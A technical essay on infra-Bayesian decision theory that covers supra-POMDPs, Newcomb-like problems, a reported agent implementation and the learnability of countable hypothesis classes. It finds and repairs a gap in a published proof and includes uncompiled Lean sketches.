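A *crisp supra-POMDP*, the partially observable version of a crisp supra-MDP, has a credal set $\Theta_0$ of distributions over the starting state, a credal set $T(s,a)$ of distributions over the next state, and a map $B$ from states to observations. A copolicy first picks a distribution from $\Theta_0$ and then, after each history of states and actions, one from $T(s,a)$. Because the agent doesn't see the states, turning a copolicy into an environment requires the extra step of averaging the copolicy's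 choices over hidden histories, weighted by their conditional probabilities given the visible history. The resulting environments generate a crisp causal law.

### From a law to a process and back

Every crisp causal law $\Lambda$ comes from some supra-POMDP. The construction in the sequence puts an environment into the hidden state. Let $E$ be the set of environments $\mu$ compatible with $\Lambda$, meaning that $\mu^\pi \in \Lambda(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. A state is a pair $(\mu,h)$, where $\mu \in E$ and $h$ is a finite history. The process starts with an empty history, and nature may draw $\mu$ from any distribution over $E$. After action $a$, the next observation $o$ has distribution $\mu(h,a)$, and the state becomes $(\mu,hao)$. The map $B$ returns the latest observation. Each $T(s,a)$ contains a single distribution, so nature has no choices after the first draw.

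In the other direction, suppose nature draws $\mu$ from $\xi$. The distribution over destinies is the $\xi$-average of the distributions $\mu^\pi$. For every continuous $f$, each $\mu^\pi(f)$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda(\pi)}[f]$, so the same bound holds for the average. By the duality between credal sets and functionals, the averaged distribution belongs to $\Lambda(\pi)$. For the reverse inclusion, $\Lambda$ is generated by some set of environments, all compatible with $\Lambda$, and nature can pick any of them with certainty. The new law therefore contains all the distributions that generate $\Lambda(\pi)$, and the two laws are equal.

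Going from a law to a process and back returns the same law, but going from a process to a law and back may return a different process. Many processes share a law, since one can always add hidden states that never affect an observation.

The sequence remarks that $E$ is convex and closed. It is closed because $\mu^\pi$ depends continuously on $\mu$. Whether it is convex depends on how two environments are mixed. The natural reading in Lean is to average $\mu(h,a)$ and $\nu(h,a)$ separately for each history, but this makes the claim false, as the earlier example of a lever that fails with probability 0.1 or 0.7 shows. The claim is true if mixing means choosing one environment at random at the start and keeping it throughout. The argument above does not use convexity of $E$, so a mechanization can leave the remark out.

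Compactness is a bigger problem. A footnote in the sequence apparently assumes the state space is compact, and the earlier results on credal sets do too. The set $E$ is compact, but the set of finite histories is infinite and discrete, so a sequence of states with longer and longer histories has no convergent subsequence. Adding the infinite histories as limit points would make the space compact, but "the latest observation" has no continuous extension to them.

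It is easier to weaken the assumption. The credal set $\Theta_0$ lives on the compact set $E \times \{\text{empty history}\}$, and every $T(s,a)$ is a single point, so all the credal sets are compact even though the state space is not. The law is also safe, because its credal sets are over destinies. A formal statement could therefore require a Polish state space (separable and completely metrizable) and compact credal sets. It would also have to add the following:

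- Copolicies and $B$ must be measurable, because the average over hidden histories is otherwise undefined when there are infinitely many states. For a general process, one must then prove that a measurable copolicy exists.
- The statement needs a convention for the first state's observation, since an environment produces its first observation only after an action.
- The construction must supply a loss and a discount factor, which are part of the published definition of a supra-POMDP but not of a law.

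When the state space is finite, as with the tigers, measurability is automatic.

### Contributions and lost probability

Nature's options have so far depended on the agent's actions, but in Newcomb's problem they depend on a prediction of the agent's policy. To model a correct prediction, the sequence makes a wrong one contradictory and represents the contradiction by removing probability.

A *contribution* on a finite set $X$ assigns each element a nonnegative number, with a total of at most 1. A *supracontribution* is a closed convex set of contributions that contains 0 and is *downward closed*, meaning that lowering any of the numbers in a member gives another member. The expected loss is again the maximum of $\sum_x \theta(x)L(x)$ over the members $\theta$. A credal set becomes a supracontribution when we add every contribution below its members, and this leaves the expected loss unchanged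 because losses are never negative.

Missing probability counts as a loss of 0, the best possible result for the agent. Nature maximizes the loss, so it avoids contradictions when a worse outcome for the agent is available. The agent can benefit from acting so that a bad outcome would contradict the prediction that leads to it.

A supracontribution, expressed as a functional $\phi$, needs a weaker rule for constants than a credal set does. Adding a constant $c \ge 0$ to every loss raises $\phi$ by at most $c$, rather than by exactly $c$ as for a credal set.

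A *semi-environment* is like an environment, except that it gives a contribution over the next observation instead of a distribution, so the probabilities can add up to less than 1. Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem needs them to add up to exactly 1. To apply it, one can add an observation called "contradiction" that receives the missing probability and then repeats forever, and afterward keep only the destinies in which a contradiction never occurs. Dropping the other destinies also drops the losses the agent suffered in them before the contradiction.

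This has an awkward consequence for infinite destinies. Suppose the bird loses 0.2 in every round until it first pulls lever 2 and 1 in every round from then on, and that this first pull removes half the probability. If it waits $n$ rounds before pulling, its discounted loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(0.2(1-\gamma^n)+\gamma^n\big) = 0.1+0.4\gamma^n.$$

For $\gamma > 0$, this falls toward 0.1 as $n$ grows, but never pulling lever 2 gives a loss of 0.2, so no policy is optimal. The earlier theorem `exists_optimal` therefore does not extend to semi-environments, and statements about them should use an infimum where the sequence has "min".

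### Newcomb's problem

A *fuzzy supra-POMDP* has supracontributions in place of the credal sets $\Theta_0$ and $T(s,a)$. If $T(s,a)$ contains only 0, written $\bot$, taking action $a$ in state $s$ is a contradiction.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only an opaque box or also take a transparent box that holds \$1,000. A predictor called Omega has put \$1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, and recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome one should expect after learning that the agent took it, and recommends taking only the opaque box.

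In general, a *Newcombian problem* $\nu$ gives a distribution over the next observation for each policy and each sequence of earlier observations. It has a fixed number of rounds $H$ and a loss for each complete outcome. The associated process $M_\nu$ stores a predicted policy and the observations so far. Nature chooses the prediction freely at the start. If the agent's action agrees with the prediction, $\nu$ determines the next observation; otherwise, the transition is $\bot$. At the end of the episode, nature chooses a new prediction.

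In Newcomb's problem, the loss is 0 for \$1 million and 1 for \$1,000. A prediction that contradicts the agent's choice also counts as a loss of 0. If the agent takes one box, the loss is 0 under either prediction, so the worst case is 0. If it takes both boxes, the worst case is a correct prediction, which leads to \$1,000 and a loss of 1. The agent should therefore take one box, which has the lower worst-case loss.

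Lean would reject two details of the published construction. The state space contains only sequences of fewer than $H$ observations, so it omits the state after the last observation of an episode. The transition table for Newcomb's problem has an entry for a state with \$1.001 million, which never occurs, instead of one for \$1 million. The general definition of the transitions covers the missing case.

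### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, a house has termites with probability 0.01, and termites would cause \$1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. It sends a letter saying that either there are no termites and the agent will pay \$1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. It sends the letter only if this is true. The loss is 1 for termites, 0.001 for paying, and 0 if neither happens.

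An agent that would pay gets the letter when there are no termites, which has probability 0.99. An agent that would refuse gets it when there are termites, which has probability 0.01. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, while causal decision theory recommends refusing.

Suppose the agent's policy is to pay. If nature predicts this, the expected loss is

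$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01099.$$

If nature predicts a refusal, then with probability 0.99 no letter arrives and the loss is 0. With probability 0.01 the letter arrives and the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that probability is removed. The expected loss is then 0, so the worst case is 0.01099.

Now suppose the policy is to refuse. If nature predicts refusal, the expected loss is 0.01 from termites. If nature predicts payment, the letter arrives with probability 0.99, and refusing removes all of that probability. The remaining 0.01 is the probability of termites without a letter, so the expected loss is again 0.01. The worst-case expected loss is 0.01, so the agent should refuse.

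The sequence works through counterfactual mugging in the same way. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$100, and on tails it pays the agent \$10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The loss is 0 for gaining \$10,000, about 0.990 for no change, and 1 for losing \$100.

| Problem and policy | Loss if prediction is right | Loss if prediction is wrong | Worst case |
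| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb, one box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb, both boxes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blackmail, pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Blackmail, refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mugging, pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Mugging, refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

In each problem, the policy with the smallest worst-case loss is also the best one when the prediction is right. An agent that follows either causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay the mugger.

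### These examples as tests for a library

All these calculations follow one formula. Let $C_\pi$ be the set of outcomes whose actions agree with $\pi$. A prediction $\pi'$ produces outcomes with the distribution $\nu^{\pi'}$, and contradictions remove those outside $C_\pi$. The worst-case loss of $\pi$ in one episode is therefore

$$\max_{\pi'}\sum_{h\in C_\pi}\nu^{\pi'}(h)\,L(h).$$

In Lean, with rational numbers (a sketch, not compiled code):

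```lean
variable {Pol Out : Type} [Fintype Pol] [Fintype Out]

def episodeLoss (ν : Pol → Out → ℚ) (agrees : Pol → Out → Bool)
    (L : Out → ℚ) (π : Pol) : ℚ :=
  Finset.univ.sup' ⟨π, Finset.mem_univ π⟩ fun π' =>
    ∑ h, if agrees π h then ν π' h * L h else 0
```

`Fintype` means that a type has finitely many elements, and `sup'` is the maximum over a nonempty finite set. The bracketed term after it proves that the set of policies is nonempty, since it contains `π`. For a specific problem, Lean can expand the maximum and the sum into explicit fractions, and its `norm_num` tactic then proves that the result equals a particular value, such as 1099/100000. `native_decide` would probably be faster, but the user would also have to trust Lean's compiler.

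Most of the work would be proving that this formula agrees with the general definition of a fuzzy supra-POMDP. That requires following the process through $H$ rounds and proving a lemma that taking mixtures, limits and smaller contributions does not change the maximum.

These examples make a good first test for a library because plausible mistakes change the answers. Suppose the library rescaled the remaining probability to 1 after a contradiction, as ordinary conditioning does. An agent that refuses the blackmail would then face termites with certainty whenever nature predicted payment. Its worst-case expected loss would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the library would return paying as the better policy. Newcomb's problem would not reveal this mistake, because its contradictions leave no probability to rescale. It would reveal the mistake of counting the probability removed by a contradiction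 as a loss of 1, because both policies would then have a worst-case expected loss of 1.

### When the process gives the right answer

Minimizing worst-case loss in the process can also select the wrong policy. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and that Omega fills the second only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. The best policies take only the second box when it is full, and get \$1 million. But in the process, nature can predict two-boxing and leave the box empty even when the agent follows one of these policies. The agent then never sees a full box, so it cannot contradict the prediction. If the loss is 0 for \$1 million, 0.999 for \$1,000 and 1 for nothing, the least worst-case loss in the process is 0.999, while the optimal loss in the original problem is 0.

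The sequence excludes such cases with a condition called *pseudocausality*. It requires that $\nu$ have an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that every policy $\pi$ whose possible outcomes all lie in $C_{\pi^*}$ is also optimal. In other words, if $\pi$ is worse than $\pi^*$, following $\pi$ must have some chance of leading to a situation where $\pi^*$ would act differently. The transparent problem violates this condition because an agent that would take both boxes if it saw them full never sees them full.

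The last theorem concerns a pseudocausal problem with finitely many rounds, repeated forever with a discount factor $\gamma$ per episode. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the minimum worst-case loss in $M_\nu$ tends to the minimum expected loss in $\nu$. Any family of policies whose losses in $M_\nu$ approach the minimum for $M_\nu$ also has losses in $\nu$ that approach the minimum for $\nu$.

Let $L^*$ be the optimal loss for one episode of $\nu$. Nature can always predict correctly, so a policy's worst-case loss in the process is at least its expected loss in $\nu$, which is at least $L^*$.

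For the other direction, suppose the agent plays $\pi^*$ in every episode. If a prediction $\pi'$ never leads to a contradiction, all its outcomes lie in $C_{\pi^*}$, so $\pi'$ is optimal by pseudocausality and the loss is $L^*$. Therefore any prediction that causes a loss above $L^*$, which we call *bad*, also loses some probability to contradiction. Since there are finitely many policies, the probability that remains after any bad prediction is at most some $q < 1$.

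In the published proof, $m$ is the number of episodes with bad predictions. The total loss is at most $q^m$, and also at most $1-\gamma^m+L^*\gamma^m$, the value if all the bad episodes come first and each has loss 1. For large $m$ the first bound is close to 0, and for small $m$ the second tends to $L^*$.

This does not work as written if the observations are random. Nature can wait to see what happens in one episode before choosing its prediction for the next, so $m$ may differ from one destiny to another. One can repair the argument by counting probability instead of episodes. Let $b_k$ be the probability that no contradiction has yet occurred and nature makes a bad prediction in episode $k$. That episode loses at least $(1-q)b_k$ of the probability, and the total loss of probability is at most 1, so the $b_k$ add up to at most $1/(1-q)$. Episode $k$ has an expected loss of at most $L^*+b_k$,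 and no episode has a weight above $1-\gamma$. The worst-case loss is therefore at most

$$L^* + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-q}.$$

This proves convergence and gives a rate. The claim about families of policies follows, because a policy's loss in $\nu$ lies between $L^*$ and its worst-case loss in the process. In Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail there are no bad predictions, so $q$ would be the maximum of an empty set. A formal proof has to treat that case separately, but the two optimal losses are equal in that case for every $\gamma$.

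A little noise makes the transparent problem pseudocausal. Suppose Omega still fills the second box with probability 0.01 when it predicts two-boxing. Let the agent take both boxes if the second is empty and only the second if it is full. In a single episode, nature can still predict two-boxing and cause an expected loss of about 0.989. But each such prediction now removes 1 per cent of the probability, so $q = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the worst-case loss is at most 0.01 above the optimum.

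### The 2026 implementation

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that uses sets of pairs $(m,b)$, as in the general theory of 2020. It stores only the extreme points of each set, evaluates every policy on a grid by its worst-case expected reward, and samples an action from the best policy. As a check, they gave the agent a single pair that encoded a Bayesian prior. Its results on four two-armed bandits exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent run with the same random seeds.

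In their test of worst-case behavior, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The agent always pulls arm 2. Its ordinary regret is at most 0.3 per round, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per round. The comparison with Bayesian agents does not show much, because those agents are certain that the probabilities lie at one corner of the allowed region. As Aryal and colleagues note, an agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

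A second bandit can contain a trap. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats the safe and risky worlds as a set, without assigning them probabilities. The Bayesian agents assign the risky world a prior probability and either act greedily or use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis from the posterior and acts on it. The regret figures are cumulative.

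| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Median regret | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
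| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent clearly outperforms Bayesian agents only when their prior is badly wrong. When nearly all worlds are safe, it does much worse. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in that case, so the agent's median regret is equivalent to 99 such pulls.

The Newcomb test uses boxes worth 1 and 10 and a predictor of adjustable accuracy. The agent chooses optimally, taking one box when the accuracy is above 0.55 and both when it is below. However, it is given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. Because the prediction is a known function of the policy, the agent is only maximizing ordinary expected reward, without contributions or contradictions. The result therefore does not test the fuzzy supra-POMDP.

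Aryal and colleagues prove no regret bound, and they acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. Some of this growth comes from how they measure regret. In the bandit with changing probabilities, always pulling arm 2 has an infra-regret of 0, but its ordinary regret can grow by 0.3 a round. Anyone proving a bound for this program would have to specify which regret it limits and for which class of hypotheses, and account for the error from the grid of policies. A more modest first step would be to prove that storing extreme points is enough. The update before rescaling is linear, so it creates no new extreme points, and a proof assistant could check this for finite sets using standard results on convex hulls.

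## Learnability of a countable class of hypotheses

An agent that knows only that its law belongs to some class needs a policy that does well under every law in the class. The central theorem about such agents is that if some family of policies learns a countable class, then the policies that minimize the average worst-case loss under a prior also learn it. The theorem is true and has a short proof, but the published argument has a gap that would show up when formalizing it in Lean.

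### Definitions in formulas and in Lean

The infra-regret of a policy $\pi$ under a law $\Lambda$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\Lambda(\pi)}[L_\gamma] - \min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda(\pi')}[L_\gamma].$$

It lies between 0 and 1, because losses do. For a class of laws $\Lambda_0, \Lambda_1, \dots$ and a prior $\zeta$ that gives $\Lambda_i$ the probability $\zeta_i$, the *average infra-regret* is

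$$\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_\gamma(\pi,\zeta) = \sum_i \zeta_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda_i).$$

The third part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* at one point uses "infra-regret" for this average. Here the word always refers to a single law.

The class is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\Lambda_i) = 0 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

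*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls this *non-anytime* learnability, because the policy may depend on the discount factor.

In Lean, with the earlier `Env`, `Policy` and `worstCase`, the definitions could look like this (none of the code in this section has been through a compiler):

```lean
open Filter Topology
variable {A O I Γ P : Type}

noncomputable def infraRegret (L : Γ → (ℕ → A × O) → ℝ)
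    (E : I → Set (Env A O)) (i : I) (γ : Γ) (π : Policy A O) : ℝ :=
  worstCase (E i) (L γ) π - ⨅ π', worstCase (E i) (L γ) π'

noncomputable def avgRegret (ζ : I → ℝ) (R : I → Γ → P → ℝ)
    (γ : Γ) (p : P) : ℝ := ∑' i, ζ i * R i γ p

def Learns (F : Filter Γ) (R : I → Γ → P → ℝ) (π : Γ → P) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, Tendsto (fun γ => R i γ (π γ)) F (𝓝 0)

def Learnable (F : Filter Γ) (R : I → Γ → P → ℝ) : Prop :=
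  ∃ π, Learns F R π
```

The type `I` indexes the hypotheses, and `E i` is the set of environments that generates the law with index `i`. `Γ` is the type of discount factors, and `L γ` is the discounted loss. `⨅` denotes the infimum and `∑'` an infinite sum. The last three definitions accept any regret function `R`, so the theorems below involve measures and credal sets only when applied to `infraRegret`.

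Mathlib expresses limits with *filters*, which are collections of sets that count as "close enough" to the limit. Here `F` consists of the sets that, for some $b < 1$, contain every discount factor $\gamma > b$, and `Tendsto f F (𝓝 0)` means that `f` tends to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. A property holds *eventually* if, for some $b < 1$, it holds for every discount factor $\gamma > b$, and *frequently* if, for every $b < 1$, it holds for some discount factor $\gamma > b$. A regret fails to tend to 0 exactly when, for some $\varepsilon > 0$, it is frequently at least $\varepsilon$.

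Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0, so an average that diverged would look like perfect performance. The infinite sum here always converges, because each term is at most $\zeta_i$, but the proof has to establish this before most lemmas about sums apply.

### Two environments that no agent can learn

The standard example of an unlearnable class uses the HeavenHell environment from Marcus Hutter's work on universal artificial intelligence. If the agent goes left in the first round, it is in heaven and has a loss of 0 in every round, and if it goes right, it is in hell and has a loss of 1 in every round. The class also contains a second environment with the two directions reversed.

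| First action | Regret in HeavenHell | Regret in the reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left | 0 | 1 |
| right | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are the same for every discount factor, so the two regrets of any policy add up to 1. If one family of policies learned both environments, the sum would have to tend to 0. The formal proof is hardly longer:

```lean
theorem not_learnable (F : Filter Γ) [F.NeBot]
    (R : Bool → Γ → P → ℝ)
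    (h : ∀ γ p, R true γ p + R false γ p = 1) : ¬ Learnable F R := by
  rintro ⟨π, hπ⟩
  have hsum := (hπ true).add (hπ false)
  simp only [h, add_zero] at hsum
  exact one_ne_zero (tendsto_nhds_unique tendsto_const_nhds hsum)
```

The two elements of `Bool` label the two environments. The proof adds the two limits, uses `h` to replace the sum of the regrets with 1, and derives the contradiction $1 = 0$ because limits are unique. The condition `F.NeBot` rules out the degenerate filter under which every function tends to every value. Proving `h` for the actual environments would require a longer proof, probably under a hundred lines, because it involves constructing them and summing a geometric series.

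Neither randomization nor a prior helps. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has regrets $1-p$ and $p$ in the two environments, which still add up to 1. If the prior gives HeavenHell probability 0.4 and the reverse 0.6, the optimal policy goes right, and its average regret is 0.4 however close $\gamma$ is to 1. The agent learns which environment it is in from its first observation, but by then it can no longer use the information.

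Adding hypotheses to an unlearnable class never makes it learnable. The class of all environments contains an unlearnable pair, so no agent can learn the whole class. The same problem arises in infra-Bayesianism because every environment generates its own law. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps as a big open question for both theories, since the real world is full of them, most notably death. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning responds to this problem by letting the agent pass some decisions to an advisor who is assumed to avoid traps. The agent can then learn which actions are safe without trying the fatal ones.

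Putting both environments into a single law solves the problem only formally. Nature can then send the agent to hell after either first action, so every deterministic policy has a worst-case loss of 1 and an infra-regret of 0. The agent therefore "learns" the law with no guarantee of doing better than the worst possible outcome.

A harm can prevent learning only if it is both permanent and avoidable. If hell lasted only $k$ rounds, a wrong first step would add $1-\gamma^k$ to the loss. For $k = 1000$, that is about 0.095 at $\gamma = 0.9999$ and 0.001 at $\gamma = 0.999999$. Extinction in the earlier tiger example is permanent but unavoidable, because nature can drive the tigers extinct with a probability of at least 0.06 a year whatever the conservation group does. The worst-case loss of every policy therefore tends to 1, and every infra-regret tends to 0. Extinction would be avoidable,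 and could prevent learning, if the group had two hypotheses, one under which managing the tigers was safe and leaving them alone was not, and one under which the reverse held.

### From finite classes to countable ones

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that a countable class of environments or laws is learnable if all its finite subsets are. Suppose the laws are numbered from 1, and let $\pi^n$ be a family of policies that learns the first $n$ of them. For each $\gamma$, let $n(\gamma)$ be the largest $n \le 1/(1-\gamma)$ for which $\pi^n_\gamma$ has infra-regret at most $1/n$ under each of the first $n$ laws. The agent follows $\pi^{n(\gamma)}_\gamma$, or any policy if no $n$ qualifies.

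To see that this works, fix $N$. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, $N$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $\pi^N_\gamma$ has infra-regret at most $1/N$ under each of the first $N$ laws. So $n(\gamma) \ge N$, and the agent's infra-regret under each of these laws is at most $1/n(\gamma) \le 1/N$. Since $N$ was arbitrary, the infra-regret under every law tends to 0. The upper limit on $n$ ensures that a largest valid $n$ exists. Mathlib's `Nat.findGreatest` returns the largest number up to a limit with a given property, so it fits this construction.

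Classes of bandits and classes of laws in which each arm has its own credal set are always learnable. Classes of supra-POMDPs with finitely many states are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 whatever nature does, a condition that excludes traps.

### The theorem and its published proof

A family $\pi^*_\gamma$ is optimal for the prior $\zeta$ if, for each $\gamma$, the policy $\pi^*_\gamma$ minimizes the average worst-case loss

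$$\sum_i \zeta_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda_i(\pi)}[L_\gamma].$$

Such policies exist by the earlier continuity results. The prior is *non-dogmatic* if every $\zeta_i$ is positive. Proposition 3 in the third part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* states that if a countable class is learnable, then any family optimal for a non-dogmatic prior learns it.

The theorem needs the condition on the prior. In the original lever example, lever 1 is the better choice in environment $\mu$ and lever 2 in $\nu$. If the prior gives $\mu$ probability 0, always stepping on lever 2 is optimal, and the regret in $\mu$ stays at 0.3.

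The published proof assumes that a family $\pi_\gamma$ learns the class and $\pi^*_\gamma$ does not, and is meant to show that $\pi^*_\gamma$ is then not optimal. It begins with the claim that the average infra-regret of $\pi_\gamma$ tends to 0. Given $\varepsilon > 0$, it chooses $N$ so that the laws after $\Lambda_N$ have total prior probability below $\varepsilon/2$. They contribute less than $\varepsilon/2$ to the average, because infra-regret is at most 1. For $\Lambda_0,\dots,\Lambda_N$, it takes $\gamma$ close enough to 1 that each infra-regret is below $\varepsilon/(2N)$.

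Dividing by $N$ fails if $N = 0$, which the proof allows when, for example, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\zeta_0 = 0.9$. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so the proof would then require an infra-regret below 0. Requiring a larger $N$ would fix this, but the division is unnecessary. The weights add up to at most 1, so if each of these infra-regrets is below $\varepsilon/2$, their contribution to the average is too.

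The serious gap comes next. Since $\pi^*_\gamma$ does not learn the class, some law $\Lambda_j$ has

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\Lambda_j) \ne 0.$$

The proof assumes that if a family of policies fails to learn the class, its regret has a positive limit, but the limit may not exist. For example, suppose the class contains only HeavenHell, and for $\gamma$ between $1-2^{-n}$ and $1-2^{-n-1}$ the family goes left if $n$ is even and right if $n$ is odd. Its regret keeps switching between 0 and 1 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. This family is not optimal, but a proof by contrapositive has to cover every family that fails to learn, including this one.

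The proof then exchanges the limit with the sum:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\sum_i\zeta_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\Lambda_i) = \sum_i\zeta_i\lim_{\gamma\to1}\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\Lambda_i) \ge \zeta_j\lim_{\gamma\to1}\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\Lambda_j) > 0.$$

The proof justifies exchanging the limit and the sum by dominated convergence. That theorem requires a convergent series that bounds the terms for every $\gamma$, which the $\zeta_i$ provide. But it also requires every term to have a limit, which the proof has not shown for $\Lambda_j$ or any other law.

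The remaining steps are sound. If the average infra-regret of $\pi^*_\gamma$ had a positive limit, it would exceed that of $\pi_\gamma$ at some $\gamma_0$. Average loss and average infra-regret differ by $\sum_i\zeta_i\min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda_i(\pi')}[L_\gamma]$, which does not depend on the policy. So $\pi^*_{\gamma_0}$ would also have a larger average loss than $\pi_{\gamma_0}$ and could not be optimal.

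The corresponding proof for ordinary environments, in the *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning*, is closer to correct. It correctly states that, for some $\varepsilon > 0$, the regret is at least $\varepsilon$ for discount factors arbitrarily close to 1. It also quotes the dominated convergence theorem in full, including the condition that each term has a limit. However, it makes the same exchange of limit and sum after checking only the bound, not that condition.

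Translating either proof into Lean would quickly expose the problem. `Tendsto` is a statement about a function and a proposed limit, so its negation does not provide a value for the limit. Mathlib's `limUnder` does denote the limit of a function, but it returns an arbitrary value when no limit exists. A statement that this value is not 0 would type-check but be useless in the proof. The lower limit always exists, but using it instead would not help, because it is 0 for the family that keeps switching.

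### A repaired proof

Let $\pi_\gamma$ learn the class, and let $\pi^*_\gamma$ be optimal for a non-dogmatic prior $\zeta$.

First, the average infra-regret of $\pi_\gamma$ tends to 0. Given $\delta > 0$, choose $N$ with $\sum_{i>N}\zeta_i < \delta/2$. For each $i \le N$ there is some $\gamma_i < 1$ such that $\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\Lambda_i) < \delta/2$ whenever $\gamma_i < \gamma < 1$. For $\gamma$ above the largest of these finitely many $\gamma_i$,

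$$\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\zeta) \le \sum_{i\le N}\zeta_i\,\frac{\delta}{2} + \sum_{i>N}\zeta_i < \delta.$$

Now suppose that $\pi^*_\gamma$ does not learn some law $\Lambda_j$. Then there are an $\varepsilon > 0$ and discount factors $g_1, g_2, \dots$ tending to 1 such that

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{g_k}(\pi^*_{g_k},\Lambda_j) \ge \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } k.$$

Infra-regret is never negative, so the average is at least the contribution of $\Lambda_j$:

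$$\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_{g_k}(\pi^*_{g_k},\zeta) \ge \zeta_j\,\varepsilon.$$

Since $\zeta_j\varepsilon > 0$, the earlier step with $\delta = \zeta_j\varepsilon$ shows that the average infra-regret of $\pi_\gamma$ is below $\zeta_j\varepsilon$ for all $\gamma$ close enough to 1. Some $g_k$ is that close. At this discount factor $\pi_\gamma$ has a smaller average infra-regret than $\pi^*_\gamma$, and therefore a smaller average loss, which contradicts the optimality of $\pi^*_\gamma$. $\square$

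The proof never takes a limit of the optimal family's regret, so it does not need dominated convergence. In the language of filters, the regret of $\pi^*_\gamma$ under $\Lambda_j$ is frequently at least $\varepsilon$, and the average regret of $\pi_\gamma$ is eventually below $\zeta_j\varepsilon$, so both hold for some $\gamma$.

An even shorter proof was already available. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* argues directly, without a contradiction, and notes that the argument also applies to laws. Written as a single chain, it is

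$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\Lambda_j) \le \frac{\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\zeta)}{\zeta_j} \le \frac{\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\zeta)}{\zeta_j} \to 0.$$

This also gives a bound for each $\gamma$. Suppose the bird's prior gives $\mu$ a probability of only 0.01, and compare the optimal policy with the earlier one that tries lever 1 fifty times. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the average regret of the fifty-trial policy is about 0.0145. Dividing by 0.01 gives 1.45, so the bound doesn't constrain the optimal policy's regret in $\mu$. At $\gamma = 0.99999$, the average is at most 0.00021, so the optimal policy's regret in $\mu$ is at most 0.021. Always stepping on lever 2 would have a regret of 0.3 in $\mu$, so the optimal policy must sometimes try lever 1, even though $\mu$ is unlikely under the prior.

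### The proof in Lean

The direct argument suits Lean better, because it needs no case where learning fails:

```lean
theorem optimal_learns (F : Filter Γ) (R : I → Γ → P → ℝ) (ζ : I → ℝ)
    (h0 : ∀ i γ p, 0 ≤ R i γ p) (h1 : ∀ i γ p, R i γ p ≤ 1)
    (hζ : ∀ i, 0 < ζ i) (hs : Summable ζ) (πopt : Γ → P)
    (hopt : ∀ γ p, avgRegret ζ R γ (πopt γ) ≤ avgRegret ζ R γ p)
    (hL : Learnable F R) : Learns F R πopt := by
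  obtain ⟨π, hπ⟩ := hL
  have havg : Tendsto (fun γ => avgRegret ζ R γ (π γ)) F (𝓝 0) := sorry
  have hterm : ∀ i γ,
      ζ i * R i γ (πopt γ) ≤ avgRegret ζ R γ (πopt γ) := sorry
  intro i
  refine squeeze_zero (fun γ => h0 i γ _) (fun γ =>
    (le_div_iff₀' (hζ i)).2 ((hterm i γ).trans (hopt γ (π γ)))) ?_
  simpa using havg.div_const (ζ i)
```

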